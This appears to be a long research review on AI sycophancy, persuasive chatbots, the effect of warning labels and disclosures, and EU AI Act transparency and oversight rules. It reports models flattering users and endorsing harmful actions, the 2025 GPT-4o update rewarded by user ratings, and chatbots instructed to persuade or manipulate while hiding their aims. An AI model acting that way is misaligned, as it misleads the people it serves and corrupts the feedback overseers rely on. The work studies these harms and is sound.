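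People found the friendly chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it adapted its views, but adapting had the opposite effect for the neutral chatbot. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) reports that people could often sense that a chatbot was trying too hard to please them when it both complimented them and changed its opinion. Without the compliments, they were much less likely to notice the change.

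When flattery was obvious enough, people apparently corrected for it without being warned. This fits Wilson and Brekke's first condition, since the friendly tone may have helped people notice that the chatbot was adapting to them. So if a model is made less effusive, it might go on agreeing with users, and they might trust it more for doing so.

The study is limited as evidence about raters because it measured trust in the chatbot, not ratings of its answers. Each person also talked to only one chatbot, whereas an annotator usually compares answers side by side and may find a difference in tone easier to spot. Opinions about self-driving cars can't be marked right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether friendliness hid factual mistakes.

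Sun and Wang propose that chatbots signal when they are adapting to a user. Such a specific disclosure might help most with the neutral chatbot, whose shifts people tended to miss. But participants in their experiment could not see the instructions that made a chatbot friendly or agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test disclosure either. They measured how accurate the warm models were, not whether people who knew about the training would still find the models honest.

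The argument that trained warmth would keep influencing raters after disclosure therefore rests on studies of human halos. Those studies may not apply to AI, because raters who learn that a developer trained a friendly tone lose a reason to read it as a sign of good intentions. But Nisbett and Wilson's students had no good reason to think that a man's views on quizzes made his accent more or less pleasant, and their ratings of his accent still changed.

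## Flattery: the GPT-4o update and the warning-label experiments

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when that is not warranted. It changes the answer itself, whereas a warm tone can distract people from the model's mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Some of the company's testers had sensed a problem before the release, but the company relied on favourable ratings from users. Researchers have since tested whether warnings protect users of sycophantic models.

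### How the update passed its tests

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, reflecting such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

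An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. The honest answer earns more reward as long as user feedback makes up less than a quarter of the total weight. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.

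The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of test questions. People seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small number of users and compares the results. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no deployment test measured it.

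Experienced staff also talk to each new model to see how it behaves, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI chose the numbers over these impressions and launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call".

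The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model trained that way should do well on such a test whether it has become more helpful or only more agreeable. A vague feeling among a few testers is also weak evidence, and a company that held back a model for every such feeling might release very little. But the testers' impressions were more independent of the training, which made them more valuable than their vagueness suggested.

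In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the testers had noticed an unwanted influence but could not identify it or say how large it was. The company knew that sycophancy was a risk, but it had no measurement of it in this model to weigh against the good ratings.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

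OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In its first account, the company had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities. Offering that choice is a doubtful remedy for sycophancy, because people who enjoy agreement can choose a personality that agrees with them.

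Most sycophancy may not come from user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training and found significant sycophancy before any preference training, and that training often had little or no further effect. This finding is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, since a badly chosen reward signal can make a model more sycophantic even if preference training usually changes little. But it suggests that better raters alone would not eliminate sycophancy.

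### Models that take the user's side

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but sycophancy was common in other models too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, explicitly endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was about 48 percentage points higher. The gap ranged from 38 to 55 points across models, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

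Cheng and colleagues also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

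When a model approves this readily, its approval is weak evidence that a user behaved well. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that they behaved well, and the model approves of everyone who did. If it also approves of 51% of those who did not, its approval should raise the user's estimate to only about 66%. A user who assumes that the model approves only of good behaviour would become certain that they had behaved well.

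Sycophancy also varies by subject. According to Anthropic figures quoted on a weblog (Willison, 2026), the company's model Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four conflicts, then read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the effect of a sycophantic reply compared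 with a disapproving one.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, varying source label (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The researchers also had participants write to the other person in the imagined conflicts. After a disapproving reply from the model, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. But participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. A developer who chose between the two models by user ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one, which left people less willing to apologise.

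The comparison does not show that sycophantic advice is worse than no advice. Participants received either an approving or a disapproving reply, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because they had found that people often took one as approval.

### Why people miss the flattery

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who already believe they were right have trouble recognising agreement as flattery, since an honest adviser might have agreed with them too. In the experiment with source labels, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective.

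In the first experiment, half the replies sounded warm and human and the other half neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how much they wanted to repair the relationship. Approval swayed people even without a warm tone, so a sycophantic model could lose its gushing language and keep most of its influence.

In the second experiment, half the participants were told that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. An AI had written every reply. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI rated its quality 0.64 points lower and their trust in the adviser's integrity 1.09 points lower. The label did not significantly change participants' judgments of the conflict.

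This experiment crossed sycophancy with the label, which gave it the four groups that a persistence share requires. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that labelling a reply as AI reduced the effect of its sycophancy. But people who know that an adviser is an AI do not necessarily know that it tends to take their side, so the result is little evidence of how a warning about that tendency would affect them.

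### Four versions of the chat window

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested that kind of warning. Their team included the lead researchers of the studies on warm models and on sycophantic advice. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. The only difference between the groups was a banner above the chat, which stayed there for the whole conversation:

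- The control group saw no banner.
- The "basic" banner stated that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The "sycophancy" banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The "impact" banner added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner made no detectable difference to any outcome. Recent legislative proposals focus on this kind of disclosure, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. The two longer banners lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had no significant effect on their views of the conflict.

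Every participant talked to the sycophantic model, so the experiment can show what the banners changed but not how much of sycophancy's effect remained. The live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues allows a rough comparison because it used a similar sycophantic model and asked many of the same questions. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations, and the live-chat figures are estimated from the study's published confidence intervals.

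| | Effect of sycophancy in the earlier live chat | Effect of the sycophancy banner | Effect of the impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.33 | not significant | −0.14 |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
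| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Both longer banners also lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. If the two experiments are comparable, the banners offset between a third and two thirds of the extra trust that sycophancy had produced, but only about a seventh of its effect on participants' feeling that they were in the right. These fractions are not persistence shares, because the experiments had different participants and a warning might also have lowered trust in a model that was not sycophantic.

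The results do not rule out a small benefit from the banners. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 standard deviations were too small to matter, and that they would treat a banner as ineffective only if its confidence interval ruled out any benefit that large. For feeling in the right, the intervals allowed a reduction of up to 0.19 with the sycophancy banner and 0.20 with the impact banner. For willingness to repair, they allowed an increase of up to 0.17 with the sycophancy banner and 0.09 with the impact banner. By this rule, only the impact banner's result for willingness to repair is evidence that a banner did not work, and the other three results are inconclusive.

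Even the most favourable figure for feeling in the right, 0.20, would undo less than a third of the effect seen in the live chat. The evidence on willingness to repair is weaker. Sycophancy had a smaller effect on it, so an increase of 0.17 would undo about two thirds of that effect.

### Why a warning might lower trust and change little else

One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that people use a warning when they deliberately evaluate the chatbot, while sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood and cared for. The banners did not measurably reduce that feeling. Another explanation they suggest is that people believe the warning about others but doubt that it applies to them, much like the bias blind spot.

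What the advice leaves out may matter as well. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a banner warning that the chatbot may be too quick to agree does not supply what is missing. Nobody gives users the correct verdict on their own quarrel either, so they cannot check the advice as they could check the line illusion with a ruler.

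The sycophancy banner was also vague. It warned that the chatbot *may* agree with people who are wrong, although the researchers had instructed it to take the participant's side every time. Participants learned this only in the debriefing, after they had answered the questions. The experiment did not test a blunter, more specific disclosure, which might have worked better.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions. Chan and Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere flattery actually works*, found that flattery between people can keep influencing someone who recognises it as insincere. That result is the closest to an impression that survives correction, because the people being flattered noticed it.

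*CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on emotional attachment to chatbots, describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues of a user who updates their beliefs in an ideally rational way. Prolonged sycophancy could still lead this user into delusional beliefs, and warnings about sycophancy were not enough to prevent this. If the model is right, part of the problem lies in the evidence users receive and would remain even if they reasoned perfectly.

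Warnings do help in some settings. They cut political persuasion by about half in the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). The chatbot there mostly argued against people's existing views, so they had more reason to resist it.

### Sycophantic advice can still be useful

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that sycophantic advice did not distort decisions in the way most experts expected. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money, forecasting share prices or dividing a sum with someone else. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either alone or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

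The ordinary chatbot favoured what people already wanted to do, giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who decided alone. If the chatbot had reinforced their views, their choices would have been further apart. On tasks with a right answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected AI advice to drive choices apart.

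Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's replies contained enough new information to outweigh their bias. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices together less than the ordinary one did, but its users' choices were still not significantly further apart than those of people who had no advice.

This result and the one from Cheng and colleagues can both be true, because Cheng's experiments compared a sycophantic adviser with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with none. A biased but knowledgeable adviser can be better than none and still worse than an honest one. The subject also matters, because a chatbot can contribute facts about investing that the user lacks, but in a quarrel it usually has only the user's account.

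The gain on tasks with right answers is the better evidence that the advice helped, because bringing choices closer together is not always an improvement. Sycophancy can do harm even on problems with right answers. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic chatbots misled novices in problem-solving tasks.

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "sycophancy". Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that researchers apply it to agreeing with false claims, praising users too much and withholding criticism. A warning that helps with excessive praise may do nothing about missing criticism, which is much harder for users to spot.

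### What a warned rater would still reward

The two studies that varied the amount of flattery suggest that users do not always want more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the study did not include an honest, more critical chatbot for comparison.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini either no special instructions or one of three personas: "objective", mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers, accuracy was 82% for the objective persona, 60% with no special instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic persona. In two further studies, about 400 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions or asked it for feedback on emails they had written.

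People rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than that version, but each group had only about 50 people per study, so the researchers could have missed small differences. Training on these ratings would do little to make an ordinary model more flattering, but it would discourage the model from becoming more honest.

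Users seemed to like the GPT-4o update even though it was more sycophantic than the previous version. They may have liked it for its changes to memory and its fresher data. OpenAI does not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the sycophancy in its accounts of the update.

The warning experiment suggests that raters who know about sycophancy would rate sycophantic replies slightly lower. With the impact banner, quality ratings fell by 0.14 standard deviations. Sycophantic replies had an advantage of about 0.33 in the earlier live chat, so if honest replies kept their ratings, an advantage of about 0.19 would remain. If ratings follow a bell curve, raters choosing between a sycophantic and an honest reply would then pick the sycophantic one about 55% of the time instead of 59%. Even a 52% preference can shift a trained model substantially, so this correction would not be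 enough. The correction would be even smaller if the warning also lowered ratings of honest replies.

Asking raters whether the advice is correct, instead of how good it is, might not solve the problem. The banners lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but barely changed their opinion of their own behaviour. Someone who still believes they were right will presumably rate advice that agrees with them as correct, whatever they think of the chatbot.

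Paid annotators may have an advantage over users here, because they often judge replies to someone else's question, so the flattery is not aimed at them. The Reddit readers in Cheng's data had no stake in the conflicts they judged, and they had ruled against every poster the models sided with. None of these experiments tested warnings on such outsiders. The signal that OpenAI added in April 2025 came from users rating replies to their own messages, so the model was flattering the people who rated it.

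## Persuasive chatbots: disclosures that halved the effect

Warnings seem to work better against chatbots that argue for a position than against chatbots that flatter. In experiments from 2026, people who were told that a chatbot might be trying to change their minds moved at most about half as far towards its position as people who weren't warned. Telling people only that they were dealing with an AI made no difference.

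### Labelling a message as AI-generated

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people held firm views. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author.

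Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the persistence share was about 1. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, which is closer to what a rater is asked to judge.

People had noticed the label and believed it. Of those shown the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those shown no label. Most readers would not have assumed an AI wrote the message without the label, but knowing this gave them little reason to judge the argument differently. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that messages built on evidence and logic are credible whoever wrote them.

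### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an identity label with a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to win support for the policy with facts and evidence and to keep this goal hidden. It behaved the same way for everyone, but participants saw different things on the screen:

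- The control group saw a plain chat window.
- The label group first saw a card explaining that they were about to talk to an AI and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the point during the chat.
- The intent group saw the same card with more information: the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and the instructions themselves, including the one to hide its goal. Their banner described the chatbot as "instructed to change your opinion".

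Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the label group and 6.3 in the intent group. The persistence share for the intent disclosure is 6.3 divided by 12.6, or 0.50. Everyone talked to the persuasive chatbot, so there was no untreated group for comparison. The calculation instead uses the change from each person's earlier answer, which assumes that support would have stayed the same without the conversation.

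Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test to check that the label made no practical difference, using a rule much like the one Ibrahim and colleagues set for their banners. The label would count as equivalent to no label if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 3.7 points of zero. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the label met this criterion.

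Almost everyone already knew what the label disclosed. In the control group, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the label may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Results from Gallegos and colleagues suggest that it might have failed even if they hadn't known.

The intent disclosure made people more likely to argue back. In the group that received it, 15.5% used an explicit phrase of disagreement, such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the control group. They also wrote slightly more messages, so leaving early does not explain the chatbot's reduced influence. Only 79% of the intent group correctly recalled the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in, which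 would put their persistence share at roughly a third.

The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure mattered. People may have resisted because they knew the chatbot's goal, or because they had learned that it was hiding something.

### A general warning before the conversation

The experiments by Orchinik and Rand included 3,208 Americans in total and used a much less detailed warning. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether murderers should receive the death penalty. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle.

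Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". The warning did not mention what this particular chatbot would do. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for.

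Overall, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), for a persistence share of about 0.52. The general warning alone reduced it by 46%. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points and the more specific warning by 3.50, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.86). But the data are compatible with a true difference of about three points in either direction, nearly as large as the effect of either warning.

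The 48% is less certain than it looks, because it is an average of percentage reductions. In points, the average reduction was 2.06, and views in the control groups moved by an average of 8.42, which would make the reduction only about a quarter. However, the two averages weight the experiments differently, and the 8.42 has a very wide margin of error. The 48% may also be too low, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and here that drift counted as persuasion. A warning cannot remove this drift, so the warnings may have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion.

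### Naming the tactic in each reply

DISARM, a chat interface that points out manipulation as it happens, had a larger effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested it on 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The chatbot could use any of 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

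After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and labeled the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a tactic. Users who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and which hidden aim it might serve. A running summary counted the tactics and aims across the conversation.

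Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a statement was. Their ratings moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.30 points with it. That is a 78% reduction, or a persistence share of 0.22. Some of the remaining 3.30 points may be drift, because the researchers steered people to topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people answer again.

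Users could resist the chatbot without confronting it. About 40% of their messages continued the conversation without any pushback, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Users were about six times as likely to dispute its advice as to challenge its motives.

DISARM used information that a real overseer would usually lack. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming any tactic and hidden aim it would use, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. The experiment shows how much an accurate disclosure can help, but nobody yet has a reliable way to produce one for a chatbot that does not reveal its plans.

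### Identity disclosure in the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, relies on the kind of disclosure that failed in these experiments. Its first paragraph requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too heavily on such systems and adjust their trust. But companies have to disclose only the system's "artificial, non-human nature".

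Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions. It also warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing messages they see too often. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label was hard to miss, and 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it, yet it did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Better presentation is unlikely to help when users already know what the notice tells them.

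These results do not undermine Article 50's other purposes. The Commission also wants to reduce impersonation and fraud, where the victim may believe they are talking to a person. Its guidelines interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly because people find it increasingly hard to tell when they are talking to an AI.

The guidelines also require AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making purchases, to disclose who they are acting for. Someone who learns that an agent represents a seller can guess its goal, though they still do not see its instructions.

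Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a disclosure of intent to the identity label, modelled on the EU's rules for political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. They recognise that the company or campaign behind a chatbot could lie about its intent, so they recommend making the disclosures binding and open to audit. Their approach also works only if someone intended the chatbot's influence. GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April 2025 because of changes to its reward signals, and an honest account of its instructions might not have mentioned flattery.

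### Why these warnings did more than warnings about flattery

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured success. A persistence share depends on how persuasive the chatbot was to begin with, so the table also gives each reduction in standard deviations. The outcome for the sycophancy banner is how strongly people felt they were in the right.

| What people learned | Persistence share | Reduction (standard deviations) |
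|---|---|---|
| They are talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | about 1 | about 0 |
| This chatbot has instructions to change their opinion (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AI models can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 0.52 | about 0.08 |
| Which tactic each reply uses (Smith and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| The chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | unknown | 0.08 (not significant) |

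The figure for Orchinik and Rand is an estimate based on their average reduction of 2.06 points, assuming that attitudes varied as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. If the estimate is roughly right, Orchinik and Rand's warning moved people about as much as the sycophancy banner did. They could detect such a small effect partly because they asked for people's views before and after the conversation, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards. The sycophancy banner may therefore have had a small effect that Ibrahim and colleagues' study could not detect.

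The intent disclosure and DISARM still had much larger effects. One of several possible explanations, though not a sufficient one, is that they gave people new information that was also a reason to doubt the argument, such as that the chatbot had picked its evidence to support one side. The information must give a reason for doubt because the AI label was news to most of Gallegos's readers and changed nothing. The explanation is still insufficient because the flattery banner also gave people a reason for doubt, and they did lower their opinion of the chatbot.

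More specific disclosures had larger effects across the studies as a whole, but Orchinik and Rand found no clear advantage when they tested this directly. The flattery banner was not unusually tentative, since their warning also described only what models "can" and "may" do.

Timing probably matters, though it cannot explain the failure of the flattery banner, which people saw from the start. DISARM worked even though its first notice came only after three replies. At the end of that study, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim and had them rate its advice again. People who had not used DISARM now rated the advice lower than before, but still higher than DISARM users did. As with repeated trivia, a late correction seems to have been weaker than an earlier one, although DISARM users had also received more detail.

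People may resist more when they think an AI is working against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. It was significantly more persuasive when the message instead described bias in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct. A flattering chatbot, by contrast, appears to be on the user's side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit this explanation less well. Their disclosure made people argue back more, and they found no evidence that this depended on whether people already supported the policy. People may resist any attempt to influence them, even towards a view they already hold.

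Another possible reason, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, is that sycophancy affects how people see themselves, while misinformation is about the outside world. People may find it easier to revise an opinion on housing than to accept that they treated a friend badly. But sycophancy affects political opinions too. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied this effect across four political topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, and the warning labels that Marvel and Ju tested in political discussions also failed. The subject of the conversation therefore seems to matter less than whether the chatbot argues for something or simply agrees.

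The best test would be to show users of a flattering chatbot the kind of disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, quoting the chatbot's instruction to take the user's side. If this reduced the flattery's effect, the earlier banners were too weak. If it didn't, people would find a chatbot's agreement harder to discount than its arguments, even when they know it would have agreed with them whatever they had done.

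### When the chatbot is right

A warning that makes people harder to persuade does not necessarily improve their judgment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to check the 12,681 factual claims their chatbot made, and the models rated 95.7% of them accurate. The intent disclosure therefore halved the influence of mostly true claims. People may have been right to resist, since a selection of true facts can mislead, but the experiment cannot show whether they were better informed afterward.

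DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is clearer on this point because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and instructed ChatGPT to change their minds while remaining truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had read the strongest warning of political bias, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the misconception altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who had read the strongest warning.

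Whether a warning helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and moves people 10 points towards whatever it argues for. On average, people move 6 points closer to the truth (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). A warning that halves the influence of true and false arguments alike reduces this to 3 points. To improve people's beliefs, a warning would have to reduce the influence of false arguments more than four times as much as that of true ones. If the chatbot were wrong most of the time, even a warning that weakened all its arguments equally would help.

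None of these experiments compared a warning's effect on true and false arguments. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which they take as a sign that it was at least partly targeted. But someone can trust AI in general and still reject a good argument from it. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

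For raters, discernment is what matters, since a warning that makes them equally sceptical of right and wrong answers leaves the reward model unchanged.

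## Trained reviewers who still follow wrong advice, and the EU rule that asks them to stay aware

Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before language models existed. It matters most when a person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, as when a doctor checks a suggested diagnosis. Employers can train these reviewers, and EU law will soon require that they know about the bias.

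The requirement is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and overrule it. Unlike Article 50, which covers informing users about the system, the awareness requirement concerns the overseers' own behavior. It serves as a general warning and doesn't indicate which outputs are wrong.

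Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for making overseers aware of automation bias.

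The article protects people affected by systems already in use, so it does not cover annotators who rate outputs for training. But both the article and warnings to annotators are based on the assumption that people who know about a bias are better able to resist it.

### A duty on developers for a bias in the workplace

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier write that the provision is, to their knowledge, the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that the Act names no other. They mainly object that the duty falls on the company that develops the system, while the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it. The developer controls the interface and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the organisation controls. A separate article requires these organisations to choose overseers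 with the necessary competence and training, but it does not mention automation bias.

Drawing on psychologists including Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), Laux and Ruschemeier describe automation bias mainly as misplaced attention. Tiredness, a heavy workload or a lack of accountability for the outcome can contribute to it. On this account, awareness is a weak remedy, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still skim cases when tired or overloaded.

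Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as met once they tell overseers that the bias exists. They argue that this should not be enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. Experiments can test whether a notice or a lesson makes oversight more effective.

### A four-minute lesson and eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. These students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the text. The other 17 read only a brief, general introduction.

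Each student then tried to solve eight maths puzzles. A screenshot of ChatGPT's solution appeared below each puzzle. Four of the solutions were correct and four were wrong. The wrong solutions looked trustworthy at first but contained errors that a careful reader could find. One used an age that was not among the four given in the puzzle. Students could adopt ChatGPT's answer or choose one of four others.

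Students who had read the lesson adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, not significantly fewer than the 55.9% adopted by the control group. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, significantly more than the 19.1% rejected by the control group.

The lesson may have created a general aversion to ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because such an aversion should also have reduced reliance on wrong answers. But reliance on wrong answers did fall by 7 points, and with so few students the true change could plausibly be anything from a drop of 27 points to a rise of 13.

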